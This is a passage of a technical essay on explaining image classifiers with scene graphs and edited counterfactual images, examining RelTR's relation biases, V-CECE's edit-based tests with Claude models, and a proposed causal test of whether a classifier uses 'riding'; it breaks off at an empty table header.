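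Dimitriou and colleagues come close to this point when they explain why they didn't repeat the teaching experiment with everyday scenes. Suppose that the bedrooms in a collection have televisions and the kitchens don't. A classifier trained on it would probably rely on the television, and "add TV" would appear repeatedly in the explanations. People would ignore this and go on recognizing kitchens by common sense, so the explanation, they write, "would be of no value to humans". That is true for the task of recognizing kitchens, but "add TV" is the most valuable thing the explanation could contain for someone who wants to know what is wrong with the classifier. It would still appear worthless in an experiment that scores people on recognizing kitchens. *V-CECE*, which edits images and gives them back to the classifier, reports a gap of this kind between human reasoning and the behaviour of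 neural networks.

The same difference appears in how papers use the word "faithful." The *U-CECE* paper calls full graphs more faithful than object sets because they preserve more of what is in the picture. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) use the word to mean agreement with the model. Their benchmark compares the influence an explanation attributes to a concept, such as a person's gender or experience, with a reference estimate of how much changing that concept affects the model's output. This test does not measure whether people find the explanation plausible.

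By this standard, the pixel-region method has an advantage that neither the surveys nor the graph scores measured. It keeps making swaps until the second half of the network changes its output, so the proposed change is known to affect the network. The object-set and graph methods only look up the labels of existing photographs. Dimitriou and colleagues object that the swaps can describe impossible birds. In one example, a striped wing turns a Gray Catbird into a Mockingbird, although the result has a ring around the eye and a grey breast, a combination that no Mockingbird in the collection has. This is a good reason not to use the explanation to learn about Mockingbirds, but a weaker objection to using it to learn about the network, whose output did change with the wing. The network might still respond differently to a real photograph, since the swap was made in its internal grid and not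 in the image.

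## How the word "riding" gets into the scene graph

In the driver and pedestrian experiments, people labelled which photographs showed drivers, but a neural network added "riding" to the descriptions. If the network adds "riding" wherever a person and a motorbike appear together, or omits it for some riders, the explanations will repeat the error.

### From pixels to triples

The network is RelTR, a scene graph generator. Older generators first find the objects in a picture and then label the relation for every pair of them. Cong, Yang and Rosenhahn (2022), in *RelTR*, skip the pairs and have the network output whole triples, using only the pixels:

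1. An image network (ResNet-50) turns the photograph into a grid of features, and further layers let each cell of the grid take in information from the others.
2. A separate branch detects objects.
3. The network holds 200 pairs of learned vectors, called queries. In each pair, one query stands for the object where the arrow starts and the other for the object where it ends. The queries draw information from the grid, from the detected objects and from each other.
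4. From each pair, the network computes two object names, two boxes that mark where the objects are, and a relation.

The generator always outputs 200 candidate triples, each with a confidence score, and the user decides how many to keep. The final graphs for the 259 driver and pedestrian photographs had between 1 and 18 relations.

Different queries come to handle different relations. In 5,000 test pictures, one query produced 21% of the "wears" triples, and two queries produced half of the "mounted on" triples.

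### Learning from incomplete graphs

Dervakos and colleagues rejected Visual Genome's own roles as too few and too inconsistent, and turned to a scene graph generator, RelTR, instead. But the version of RelTR they presumably used had learned its relations from Visual Genome.

The inconsistency starts with the vocabulary, because Visual Genome's workers described relations in their own words. In *Unbiased Scene Graph Generation from Biased Training*, Tang, Niu and colleagues (2020) count about 37,000 different relation names, 92% of which occur ten times or fewer. Researchers therefore usually train on the 50 most frequent relations and 150 most frequent objects, as Cong and colleagues did. Even this short list has both "wearing" and "wears", so a generator can assign different roles to two riders who both wear helmets.

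Relations missing from the annotations do more damage. During training, a matching algorithm pairs each annotated triple with one of the 200 predicted triples, and the remaining predictions are trained towards "no relation". If the annotators forgot to record that a man is riding, a prediction that correctly includes "riding" has no match, so training pushes it towards "no relation" too. Cong and colleagues relax this rule for the two objects in a triple, which don't count as errors if their names are right and their boxes fit well, but they don't relax it for the relation.

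Training on such data can also make an inconsistent omission consistent. Suppose annotators wrote "on" for 60% of the cyclists and "riding" for 40%, and nothing in the pictures predicts which word they chose. A network that always outputs the most probable word will then produce "on" for every cyclist. Its descriptions are more consistent than the annotations, which is what Dervakos and colleagues wanted from a generator, but they never include "riding". The prominence of (man, on, bike) in the 2024 chart suggests that this happened to some extent with the driver photographs, though not completely, since "riding" was a frequent insertion.

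### What the scores measure

The standard score for generators is *recall*. Recall at 50 is the share of a test picture's annotated triples that appear among the generator's 50 most confident triples. To match, a triple must name both objects and the relation correctly and have boxes in roughly the right place. RelTR's recall at 50 is 27.5%. It rises to 64.2% when the correct object names and boxes are filled in, so about half of the misses come from the objects rather than the relations.

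Some of RelTR's remaining misses come from flaws in the annotations. Cong and colleagues show a street picture for which the nine most confident triples are all correct, yet they cover only 5 of the 12 annotated triples. For a picture of a woman at a computer, six of the nine are valid, but the score is 0. The annotators had recorded (woman, wearing, leg) but not that she was wearing a shirt.

Common relations such as "on" and "has" dominate recall, so researchers also calculate *mean recall*, which averages the recall of all 50 relations so that each counts equally. RelTR's mean recall at 50 is only 10.8%. Cong and colleagues divide the relations into three groups by how often they occur in the training data. At 100 triples per picture, mean recall is 30.6% for the common group, 14.4% for the middle group, which includes "riding", and 5.0% for the rare group. RelTR may well do better on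 "riding" than the middle group's average, since people on vehicles tend to be large and easy to see.

These scores have two limitations for the driver experiment. They allow 50 or 100 triples per picture, while the graphs in the experiment kept about nine, and recall doesn't directly penalize false triples. A generator that output "riding" for every person near a motorbike would get full credit for the riders and no penalty for the pedestrians, unless the false triples pushed correct ones off the list. Zellers, Yatskar and colleagues (2017) explain in *Neural Motifs* that the field accepts this because the annotated graphs are incomplete, so a triple missing from them may still be true. That is a good reason to use recall, but recall doesn't measure how often "riding" appears where nobody is riding.

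### Guessing the relation from the objects

A false "riding" is a serious possibility because the relation between two objects can usually be guessed from their names. Zellers and colleagues tested this on Visual Genome's annotations. From the two objects' names alone, the most frequent relation for that pair was correct 70% of the time, and the five most frequent included the correct one 97% of the time. Part of the reason is that half of the relations are about position and 41% are about parts, possessions and clothing, such as a house having windows. Activities, which would include riding, make up less than 9%.

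They then built a generator that exploits this. It detects the objects, looks up the most common relation for each pair of object names, and outputs that relation if the two boxes overlap. It uses the image only to find the objects. Its recall at 50 was 26.2%, compared with 27.2% for their full neural network. RelTR, five years later, scored only 1.3 points higher than the lookup table, and part of that gap may come from its better object detection.

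RelTR doesn't contain a lookup table, and Cong and colleagues present this as an advantage over generators that favour whatever relation is popular for a pair of objects. But a network trained on Visual Genome can learn the same statistics from the pixels, since it can recognise objects such as a man and a motorbike in the image. They report a recall at 50 of 1.8% for triples that don't occur in the training data, which suggests that RelTR depends heavily on familiar combinations. Such triples are often hard for other reasons too, so this result doesn't show how much of the low recall comes from guessing the relation from the pair of objects.

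The driver experiment provides some evidence against the most extreme version of this worry. The edits added riding more than anything else, even though both classes contain people and motorbikes or bicycles. If RelTR chose relations from the objects' names alone, it would describe the person and the vehicle in the same way in both classes, and the edits would hardly ever add riding. RelTR must therefore have responded to something that differs between the drivers and the pedestrians.

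That something may not be riding, since the lookup table with the overlap rule would probably also pass this test, at least partly. A rider's box always overlaps the motorbike's, while someone standing a metre to the side has a separate box and gets no relation. RelTR also takes the whole photograph as input, including the helmet and the open road. If it outputs "riding" because of the road, an explanation that adds "riding" is really about the road, and readers couldn't tell this from the explanation.

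### Subtracting the guess

Tang and colleagues tried to remove the bias toward common or vague relations from generators that had already learned it. They trace the bias to several causes. Some relations are more common (more people than dogs carry bags), some are easier to label ("beside" a table instead of "eating on" it), and people tend to write "on" a bike even when they mean "riding" it. As a result, the generator labels people walking, sitting and lying on a beach all as "on" the beach, and the graph adds little to a list of objects.

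Their method runs the generator twice. The first run is normal. In the second, they replace the visual features of the two objects with a neutral value but keep the objects' names and the rest of the scene. The second run therefore shows what the generator would output from context alone, and they subtract its scores from those of the first. With invented scores for a man and a motorbike, it could look like this:

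| | on | riding | near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man riding, normal run | 5.5 | 5.0 | 1.0 |
| Man standing beside it, normal run | 4.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| Either picture, features blanked | 5.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| Man riding, after subtraction | 0.5 | **2.0** | −1.0 |
| Man standing beside it, after subtraction | −0.5 | −0.5 | **2.0** |

In the normal runs, "on" has the highest score for both pictures. After the subtraction, the rider gets "riding" and the bystander gets "near".

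The subtraction can also remove real evidence. In the simpler of the two designs that Tang and colleagues test, the score for a relation is a sum,

$$y = W_x x + W_v v + z$$

where x holds the visual features of the two objects, v those of the region that encloses both, z is the contribution of the two names, and the W's are learned weights. Blanking the objects replaces x with x̄ and leaves v and z alone, so the difference is

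$$W_x\,(x-\bar{x})$$

The names are removed, as intended, but so is the enclosing region, where a leg across the saddle would be visible. Some of that information remains in x because the box around a rider contains the legs and part of the motorbike.

Subtraction improves scores on rare relations but lowers them on common ones. In Cong and colleagues' comparison, it raised the mean recall of Zellers and colleagues' network from 5.7% to 8.2% but lowered its ordinary recall from 27.2% to 16.9%. Some of that loss doesn't reflect real mistakes, since "standing on" counts as an error if the annotator wrote "on". Tang and colleagues stopped using ordinary recall for this reason. *Learning Structured Representations of Visual Scenes* (2022) describes later methods that instead give classes different weights during training or transfer knowledge from a less biased network. Cong and colleagues also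 tried a correction for rare relations on RelTR, which raised mean recall for the middle group, which includes "riding", from 14.4% to 19.4%.

### Testing a relation before accepting it

Recent generators can use relation phrases beyond a fixed list of 50, which makes guessing easier still, because the language models behind them have learned which phrases sound plausible. Guang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CAGE-SGG*, address this by adding a check. Their system proposes ten relations for each pair of objects and estimates what kind of evidence each one needs, such as contact, support or depth. It then disturbs that evidence, for example by masking an object or altering the geometry, and separately changes things that shouldn't matter, such as the background. If s is the original score for a relation, s⁻ the score with the evidence disturbed and s⁰ the score with only irrelevant things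 changed, the check computes

$$q=\mathrm{softplus}(s-s^-)-\lambda\,|s-s^0|$$

and adds a multiple of q to s. (Softplus is a smooth function that is close to 0 for very negative numbers and close to the number itself for large positive ones, and λ is a weight.) A relation gains if its score depends on the evidence and stays stable otherwise.

The table shows how the generators compare on Visual Genome when they have to find the objects themselves:

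| Generator | Recall at 50 | Mean recall at 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup table with overlap rule | 26.2% | not given |
| Zellers and colleagues' network | 27.2% | 5.7% |
| The same network with subtraction | 16.9% | 8.2% |
| RelTR | 27.5% | 10.8% |
| RelTR with correction for rare relations | 25.9% | 14.2% |
| CAGE-SGG | 35.8% | 15.9% |

CAGE-SGG has the best ordinary recall by a wide margin, but it still finds fewer than one in six annotated triples when every relation counts equally. That mean recall is the highest in Guang and colleagues' own comparison, but the comparison omits DT2-ACBS, an older method built for rare relations. Cong and colleagues list a mean recall of 22.0% for DT2-ACBS. For relations left out of training, CAGE-SGG reaches 17.6%, compared with 12.8% for VL-IRM, a generator from 2025.

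The most relevant test for drivers and pedestrians uses familiar pairs of objects in unusual relations, such as a person and a horse when the person isn't riding. A person standing beside a motorbike is the same kind of case. CAGE-SGG got 63.8% of the test cases right, VL-IRM 54.1% and the 2017 network 41.7%. The check helps, but even CAGE-SGG was wrong more than a third of the time.

Guang and colleagues also measure how often a generator is confident about a relation that their check contradicts. This "hallucination rate" is 12.8% for CAGE-SGG and 20.7% for VL-IRM. The comparison is biased towards CAGE-SGG because its training rewards passing the same kind of check. CAGE-SGG's rate is also exactly 12.8% on the test with unusual relations, where every other generator's rate is higher, so the number may have been copied from one table to the other.

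Masking the motorbike should lower the score for "riding" both when the generator used evidence that the person is riding and when it assigned the label only because a motorbike was present, so this test can't distinguish the two. Altering the geometry is more informative because it keeps both the person and the motorbike, and it worked somewhat better than masking in Guang and colleagues' comparison.

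### How errors hide the role

In the earlier example, where ten incomplete driver descriptions supplied many of the explanations, only one class had errors. Suppose now that both classes have them, again at invented rates. The generator misses the riding in 10% of the 190 driver photographs and wrongly writes "riding" in 30% of the 69 pedestrian photographs. When it doesn't write "riding", it writes "near".

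| | "riding" | "near" |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | 171 | 19 |
| Pedestrians | about 21 | about 48 |

The role is still informative, since 90% of the drivers have it and only 30% of the pedestrians do. For the 48 correctly described pedestrians, matching a correctly described driver requires one edit, from "near" to "riding", that matching any of the 19 misdescribed drivers does not. The 21 pedestrians with a false "riding" already match the 171 correctly described drivers on this role, so only the misdescribed drivers require an edit to it. In both cases the search favours pairs in which one description is wrong, because the error makes the two descriptions more alike.

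How much this matters depends on the rest of the descriptions. Suppose the other differences between a pedestrian and a driver photograph take between 0 and 9 edits, with each number equally likely and independent of the others. The chance that at least one of the 19 faulty drivers needs no other edits is

$$1-0.9^{19}\approx 0.86$$

and such a driver beats every correctly described one. So a tenth of the drivers would supply at least 86% of the explanations for the 48 pedestrians, and none of those explanations would mention riding. The 21 other pedestrians would almost certainly find a perfect match among the 171. Riding's importance score would be at most about 0.09, although simply subtracting the shares, 90% minus 30%, gives 0.6.

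If the other differences take between 0 and 99 edits, the one-edit handicap matters much less. The faulty drivers win outright about 20% of the time, which is still twice their share, and riding scores about 0.5. RelTR's graphs for the real photographs contain around ten objects and nine relations, so they are probably closer to this second case. Riding was indeed far ahead in the 2023 chart.

The network in the 2024 search ignores role names, so the search does not favor the faulty drivers in this way. With the same invented rates, riding would score about 0.6 on average.

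### Replacing the generator with captions

Dimitriou and colleagues checked whether their results depended on RelTR by building graphs from captions of the same 259 photographs. BLIP, an image-captioning model, generated a one-sentence caption for each photograph, and a parser turned the caption into a graph. A caption such as "a man riding a motorcycle down a street" would give a riding relation and little else. The caption-based graphs had an average of 3.20 objects and 1.76 relations, compared with 9.73 and 9.37 for the graphs from RelTR.

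The combined edits from "pedestrian" to "driver" were broadly similar in both versions. Both often inserted "riding", and their edits to objects alone were mostly noise. Dimitriou and colleagues conclude that their method is consistent across ways of describing images.

The agreement between RelTR and the captioning model shows that "riding" is not a by-product of RelTR's 200 queries, its list of 50 relations or the cutoff for its triples, because the captioning model has none of these. "Riding" also doesn't depend on the many background objects in RelTR's graphs, since a caption leaves most of them out.

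Both models could still infer "riding" from the presence of a person and a motorbike. Captions and scene graphs both come from people describing photographs, and a person photographed with a motorbike is usually riding it. If BLIP learned from COCO's captions, as captioning models commonly do, the two models also shared some training photographs, because Visual Genome and COCO overlap. Both could then output "riding" for a customer sitting on a motorbike in a showroom. Suppose each model falsely outputs "riding" for 30% of the pedestrians. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about the same pedestrian 9% of the time, but if they shared the same shortcut, this could be up to 30%. The combined edits could look identical in either case, because they depend on how often "riding" appears in each class, not on whether both models are wrong about the same people.

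Comparing the two descriptions of each photograph would show how much they agree, but checking both against the class labels would be more direct. The researchers sorted the photographs by whether someone was on the vehicle, so the labels already show which photographs should have "riding" in their descriptions. Counting the driver photographs without the role and the pedestrian photographs with it would give both error rates for each way of describing images, without any new annotation. Someone would have to look at the photographs of the few people who are sitting on a parked vehicle.

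## Changing the picture and asking the classifier again

Even if every "riding" in the scene graphs is correct, a retrieved counterfactual contains very little information about the classifier, because the search uses only its labels. For the 259 driver and pedestrian photographs, any explanation E has the form

$$E=g\big(F(x_1),\,F(x_2),\dots,F(x_{259});\,D\big)$$

where F(x₁) is the label of the first photograph, D is the set of descriptions, and g is the whole procedure of measuring distances, searching and listing edits. Two classifiers that agree on all 259 labels get the same explanation, whatever g is. Better scene graphs change D, and exact graph edit distances or role-aware networks change g, so none of these improvements can tell the two classifiers apart.

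If every rider in the collection has a bent knee and no pedestrian does, a network that responds to bent knees would get the explanation "add riding". The same would happen with a network that responds to asphalt across the bottom of the picture, if only the riders' pictures have it and all of them do.

Even disagreements can go unnoticed, because the search for a given pedestrian stops at the nearest driver and the labels of photographs further away make no difference. If a network applied the label "pedestrian" to every driver photograph left out of the 2023 explanations, the explanations for the original 69 pedestrians would stay the same, and there would be new ones for the misclassified drivers.

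The guarantee of validity from Dervakos and colleagues adds no information about the classifier either. The classifier had put the retrieved photograph in the target class before anyone listed an edit, so the guarantee holds for any list of edits, sensible or not. The researchers name dependence on the explanation dataset as the method's main limitation.

### One network, two collections

How much the collection matters is clearest when the network stays the same and only the collection changes. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, did this with a network trained on the Places photographs. They explained its predictions once with ADE20k (19,733 photographs) and once with Pascal (10,103), two collections in which people have marked objects and their parts. Their simplest method fits a weighted sum of the marked objects to the network's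 predictions and lists the objects with the largest weights:

| Predicted scene | Explained with ADE20k | Explained with Pascal |
|---|---|---|
| Hockey arena | grandstand, goal, ice rink, scoreboard | plaything, road |
| Cornfield | field, plant, sky, streetlight | tyre, sky, dog, water, signboard |
| Bedroom | bed, cup, tapestry, lamp, blind | bed, frame, wood, sofa, bedclothes |

The dog in the cornfield probably comes from Pascal, where 12% of the photographs contain a dog, compared with 0.5% in ADE20k.

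Methods that look inside the network were no more stable. One names individual neurons after the objects that activate them most, and it gave 60 of 123 neurons very different names depending on which of the two collections it used. It named neuron 239 "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Another method finds a direction in the network's internal numbers for each concept. For 32 concepts, the directions from the two collections had an average similarity of only 0.078, where 1 means they are the same. Each direction was still fairly good at detecting its concept.

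Some of the differences come from vocabulary, since a collection supplies only the words its annotators used. None of these methods lists edits between photographs, so the results apply to retrieved counterfactuals only by analogy, but the analogy is close because both kinds of explanation depend on which things appear together in the collection. The results are also a reason to distrust the check on the bedroom classifier, where two collections that shared many photographs produced similar edits.

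Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend a collection that resembles the network's training data. Such a collection is useful for describing how the network behaves on similar data, but it doesn't help to find out whether the network uses riding or asphalt. If riders in the training data are always on asphalt, they will probably be on asphalt in the collection too. Testing which one the network uses requires pictures that show one without the other, such as a rider on grass.

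They also question whether a network could use the concepts that appear in its explanations. The concepts for "bathroom" were toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and each was harder for a simple classifier to learn than "bathroom" itself. If "riding" is also harder to learn from pixels than "driver", a network is unlikely to detect riding first and then use it to classify the person as a driver.

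### Painting the edits in

The obvious remedy is to carry out the proposed edits on the original picture and ask the classifier again. *V-CECE*, which Spanos, Lymperaiou and colleagues presented in 2025, does this for objects. It starts with a retrieved counterfactual, using lists of objects and the matching from the bedroom experiment, and then makes the edits one at a time:

1. Choose the next edit, such as removing a car.
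2. Find the object with a detector and outline it with a second model. For an insertion, mark the place where the new object should go.
3. Have an image generator, Stable Diffusion, repaint the marked area.
4. Give the new picture to the classifier. Stop if the label has changed, and otherwise go back to the first step until no edits remain.

There are three ways to choose the next edit. In the "local" version, the vision-language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet picks one of the remaining edits based on the current picture. The "global" version starts with the edits that have the highest importance scores across the whole collection. The "local-global" version uses only the edits proposed for this picture but applies them in order of global importance.

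Spanos and colleagues didn't train the generator on the photographs they were explaining. A generator trained on them could have learned their biases. If cars in the collection always stood next to traffic lights, for example, the generator might remove the light along with the car, and the classifier's reaction would then be poor evidence of the car's effect.

The main test used street scenes from BDD100K, the driving collection, with the classes "stop" and "move" for what the car with the camera should do. The classifiers were four conventional image networks and several versions of Claude from 2024 and early 2025, which received the picture with a written instruction. The ranges cover the three ways of ordering the edits:

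| Classifier | Label changed | Average number of edits |
|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | 84.8–88.9% | 4.8–5.4 |
| ConvNeXt | 81.4–95.4% | 4.9–5.9 |
| Swin | 82.6–94.1% | 4.7–5.4 |
| EfficientNet | 87.8–98.1% | 3.8–4.1 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 95.1–95.6% | 3.1–3.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 96.6–98.1% | 2.4–3.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 98.5–99.8% | 3.0–3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning | 96.4–98.2% | 3.8–4.4 |

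For 11% to 15% of the pictures, DenseNet's label stayed the same even after all the proposed edits had been made. The paper states that if all the edits are applied, "the predicted class is guaranteed to change", but this guarantee applies to the photograph retrieved as the counterfactual. The edited picture at best contains the same objects as that photograph, and it keeps the original street, light and camera angle. A classifier that responds to any of these may therefore give the same label as before. Some failures may also have occurred because the generator painted an object badly.

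The successes are harder to interpret, because there is no comparison with irrelevant edits. Suppose a network changes its label with a probability of 15% after each edit, whatever the edit is. If 13 edits are available, roughly the number that retrieval methods list for everyday scenes, the label changes for

$$1-0.85^{13}\approx 88\%$$

of the pictures, after 4.9 edits on average. DenseNet's best result was 88.9% after 4.8 edits. This doesn't show that DenseNet ignores the content of the edits, but these two numbers alone can't rule it out. Making the same number of random edits to each picture would have settled the question.

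Spanos and colleagues conclude that the Claude models judge scenes at a human level and the conventional networks don't. The most frequent edits give this some support. Those for Claude 3.5 Sonnet remove cars, poles, streetlights and people, while those for the conventional networks follow no clear pattern. But a pole or streetlight beside the road doesn't stop a car unless it holds a traffic light. The numbers also don't separate the two groups cleanly. EfficientNet needed about as many edits as Claude 3.7 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning. The most important concept scored 0.23 for both Claude 3 Haiku and DenseNet, compared with 0.37 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

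The classifiers also had slightly different tasks. The Claude models received an instruction to decide whether the car has to stop or move based on its surroundings, and to pay attention to what defines each class, while DenseNet received only pixels. That instruction gives the Claude models an advantage when the standard is how people judge the traffic situation.

### People change their minds earlier

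In a survey, 31 people saw an original "stop" picture followed by the numbered pictures from each round of editing. They chose the picture at which the label should change to "move", or answered that it never should, and said whether the picture had severe visual errors.

| Classifier | Edits until the classifier changed its label | Edits until people did | Pictures without severe errors |
|---|---|---|---|
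| DenseNet | 5.22 | 2.21 | 59.7% |
| ConvNeXt | 7.35 | 2.27 | 34.2% |
| Swin | 6.31 | 2.25 | 56.7% |
| EfficientNet | 5.96 | 2.66 | 30.2% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.91 | 1.88 | 69.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.19 | 1.33 | 81.2% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2.50 | 1.37 | 80.0% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet with step-by-step reasoning | 4.33 | 2.69 | 70.0% |

About 40% of DenseNet's pictures had visible errors. In one place, the paper's text gives this share as 59.7%, but the table gives 59.7% as the share without errors. The table must be right, because the appendix reports 64.58%, 57.89% and 56.67% correct pictures for the three orderings, which average 59.71%.

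In one example, a car blocks the road ahead, and the first edit removes it. People and Claude 3.5 Sonnet then switch to "move", but DenseNet keeps "stop" for five more edits, including ones that remove the pavement on the left and a building on the right.

The survey could hardly have found that people change the label later than the classifier does. Each sequence ended when the classifier changed its label, so people could pick that picture or an earlier one, but not a later one. Someone who thought the classifier had switched too soon could only answer that the label should never change, and that answer has no number to include in the average. If a classifier switches after one edit, the only number a person can choose is 1, which looks like perfect agreement. Classifiers that switch quickly, as most of the Claude models did, therefore tend to look more human. The share of "never" answers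 would show whether they switched for reasons that people accept, but the paper doesn't report it.

The survey pictures also weren't typical for every classifier. EfficientNet needed 5.96 edits on them, compared with about 4 on the full set, and ConvNeXt needed 7.35, compared with 5 to 6. DenseNet's 5.22 is in line with its full-set results, so its gap of three edits is the most reliable among the conventional networks.

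### Was it the edit or the paint?

DenseNet's resistance to changing its label in the blocked-road example could mean that the label doesn't depend on the car. It could also mean that removing the car left a smear where the road should be, and that DenseNet still treated the smear as an obstacle. Cars close to the camera are large, and Spanos and colleagues note that removing them often leaves visible traces. They also found that most classifiers' confidence in their labels fell as the edits accumulated, which they attribute to such errors.

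V-CECE raises the same objection to earlier methods, arguing that if a generator adds a blob that resembles a bus, it is unclear whether the classifier recognises a bus or merely reacts to the changed pixels. The objection also applies to V-CECE, which paints its edits with Stable Diffusion. But V-CECE adds a name and an outline to each edit, so a user at least knows what the blob was supposed to be.

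Claude's part in the editing is another possible source of bias. Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose the order of the local edits, and for every ordering it decided where a new object should go and what should appear behind a removed one. Claude models then classified the edited pictures. Choosing the order doesn't seem to have helped Claude, because the local version was the worst of the three for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which needed 3.10 edits with it and 2.44 with the local-global version. All four conventional networks, by contrast, had their highest success rates with the local version. Choosing what to paint could still have helped Claude, because the pictures contain what one Claude model predicted would be there. Repeating the test with a different model making these choices would show how much this matters.

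### Two or three edits instead of twelve

On the random Visual Genome collection from 2024, *V-CECE* reports far fewer edits than the retrieval methods:

| Method | ResNet18 | Claude 3 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval with object sets | 12.15 | 12.83 | 12.81 |
| Retrieval with graphs | 12.18 | 12.88 | 12.84 |
| V-CECE | 2.5–2.6 | 2.1–2.7 | 2.7–3.0 |

These numbers measure different things. A retrieval method lists everything that separates two pictures, while V-CECE works through such a list and stops as soon as the label changes, so it would need fewer edits even if it made them in random order. The retrieval figures for ResNet18 also include only edits to objects. With relations included, the totals that Dimitriou and colleagues reported were close to 20.

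The comparison is still a useful test of the retrieved explanations. If two or three edits out of twelve are enough to change the label, roughly four in five were unnecessary for that picture, and a reader would be wrong to take the whole list as the reason for the label. The same thing happens in the global explanations. For bedrooms and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the retrieval method gave 121 edits nonzero importance, and V-CECE gave only 12.

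But a label can change easily even when the right edit didn't come first. The Places categories include many similar kinds of room, and a classifier that scores two of them almost equally may switch after any change to the image. Random edits would provide the missing comparison here too.

The gap between conventional networks and Claude on BDD100K also does not appear on these photographs. ResNet18 needed about as many edits as the Claude models, and its label changed for 96% to 98% of the pictures. The gap may therefore have more to do with the stop-or-move task, or with how those networks learned it, than with conventional networks in general.

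### Edits that V-CECE can't propose

V-CECE can add or remove a motorbike, but it can't move a person from beside a motorbike onto its seat. Spanos and colleagues leave out relations between objects, so they skip the Visual Genome collection that has many of them. V-CECE would have no edits to make for the two street photographs from the beginning.

Newer generators of counterfactuals don't fill this gap. In *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026) built a classifier of named concepts into the image generator, so that users can switch a concept on or off and get a matching picture. They tested it on faces, where the concepts are attributes of one person. If the system were trained on street photographs with "a person is riding" as an attribute, switching on "riding" might also add a helmet and a road, because the system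 preserves correlations between concepts. That helps make the picture plausible, but it would defeat a test of whether the classifier being explained uses riding.

### A test for riding

Bjøru, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Causal Concept-based Model Explanations*, provide a way to state exactly what such a test should measure. They treat a picture x as the output of a function α with two inputs, the named concepts z and everything else w:

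$$x=\alpha(z,w)$$

Explaining a classifier then means changing a concept in z, keeping w as it was, making the new picture and observing the classifier's output ŷ. For riding, the quantity of interest is the *probability of sufficiency*:

$$P\big(\hat y_{\,do(\text{riding}=1)}=\text{driver}\;\big|\;\hat y=\text{pedestrian},\ \text{riding}=0\big)$$

This is the probability that the classifier would have output "driver" if the person had been riding, given that the person wasn't riding and the classifier output "pedestrian". The word *do* marks a deliberate change to the picture, rather than finding another picture in which someone is riding.

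Making the change also requires deciding what else should change with it. Bjøru and colleagues use a causal model of the concepts for this. If the model includes an arrow from riding to wearing a helmet, because people put on helmets to ride, then setting riding to 1 may add a helmet. If the aim is to test whether the classifier uses riding itself, the model should have no such arrow, and a bareheaded pedestrian should become a bareheaded rider. Other changes are unavoidable, because someone who sits on a bicycle covers the seat and has a leg on each side.

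A practical version of the test could start with the 69 pedestrian photographs. For each one, an editor produces a picture of the same person riding the same vehicle, with the helmet and background unchanged. It also makes a control picture, in which the person stands on the other side of the vehicle. The control changes about as many pixels and leaves similar traces of editing, but nobody is riding. In another picture, the person stays where they were and asphalt replaces the paving. With invented scores for "driver", three networks might respond like this:

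| Picture | Network that uses riding | Network that uses the road surface | Network that reacts to repainting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, standing on paving | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Control, standing on the other side | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.60 |
| Riding, same paving | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.62 |
| Standing, asphalt instead of paving | 0.11 | 0.88 | 0.61 |

All three networks could have given the 259 photographs the same labels. Without the control, the last network would seem to use riding, since its score rises from 0.10 to 0.62 and its label changes. Comparing the riding picture with the control avoids this mistake:

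$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[s\big(x_i^{\text{ride}}\big)-s\big(x_i^{\text{control}}\big)\Big]$$

Here s is the score for "driver" and n is the number of photographs. With these scores, Δ is 0.78 for the network that uses riding, 0.01 for the one that uses the road surface and 0.02 for the one that reacts to repainting. Scores are better than labels here because they also show changes too small to alter the label. With 40 usable photographs, the standard error of Δ is about 0.05 if the differences have a standard deviation of 0.3.

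This version separates riding from helmets and backgrounds, but not from leg position, because nobody can ride a bicycle without positioning their legs in roughly that way. An extra picture could show the person astride a low wall next to the parked bicycle. If that raises the score as much as riding does, the network responds to the posture and the bicycle isn't needed. The test should also take riders off their vehicles, because even if riding is enough for the network to classify someone as a "driver", a helmet may be enough too.

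The classifier in this test could be a network trained on the rider and person labels of a driving dataset, or a vision-language model given a written instruction, as in V-CECE.

### Can an editor put someone on the motorbike?

The hardest part is making the riding picture, because the person has to change posture and position but still look like the same person, and most editing methods were built to change colours, styles or single objects. *InteractEdit* (Hoe, Hu and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem, and in one example turns a person holding a skateboard into the same person riding it. The system learns separate representations of the person, the object and the background from a single photograph. It limits how much the image generator can adapt to that photograph, so that the generator learns what the person looks like but not how they are standing. The generator then makes a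 new picture from a prompt that combines the three representations with the new relation.

They tested it on 100 edits of 28 photographs, with ten attempts at each. A separate detector found the intended relation in 50.4% of the results, compared with 39.0% for the next best method. The score for preserving the person and object was 0.558, on a scale where 1 means the same appearance. Some other methods scored above 0.6 but showed the intended relation in fewer than 20% of the results, because they left the original picture largely unchanged.

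Hoe and colleagues left the background out of their scores because some changes of relation require a new background. That is reasonable for an editing tool, but it is the most worrying omission for the riding test. A generator trained on many images of riders on open roads may well replace the pavement with a road, so that the edit changes the background as well as the relation.

Their next system, *OneHOI* (Hoe, Hu and colleagues, 2026), allows more control because the user can draw boxes for the person and the object. In the published examples, the changes stay within these boxes. To train the system, they generated many edited pictures and discarded about 90%, mostly because the relation was wrong or the person or object had changed too much. This high rejection rate suggests that such edits need to be checked before they are used.

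In *Taming I2V models for Image HOI Editing*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) use a model to turn the photograph into a short video of the action, then take a frame from it as the edited picture. If the video goes wrong, a second model examines where the error occurred and a third rewrites the instruction. Their benchmark uses a vision-language model to compare the original and edited pictures and score the relation, the person and the object separately.

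The table shows how well several editors produced the requested relation on the two benchmarks. The first column uses the 100 edits from 2025, and the second uses the 357 basic edits from Gao and colleagues. A dash means that there is no result:

| Editor | Relation found by a detector | Relation scored by a vision-language model |
|---|---|---|
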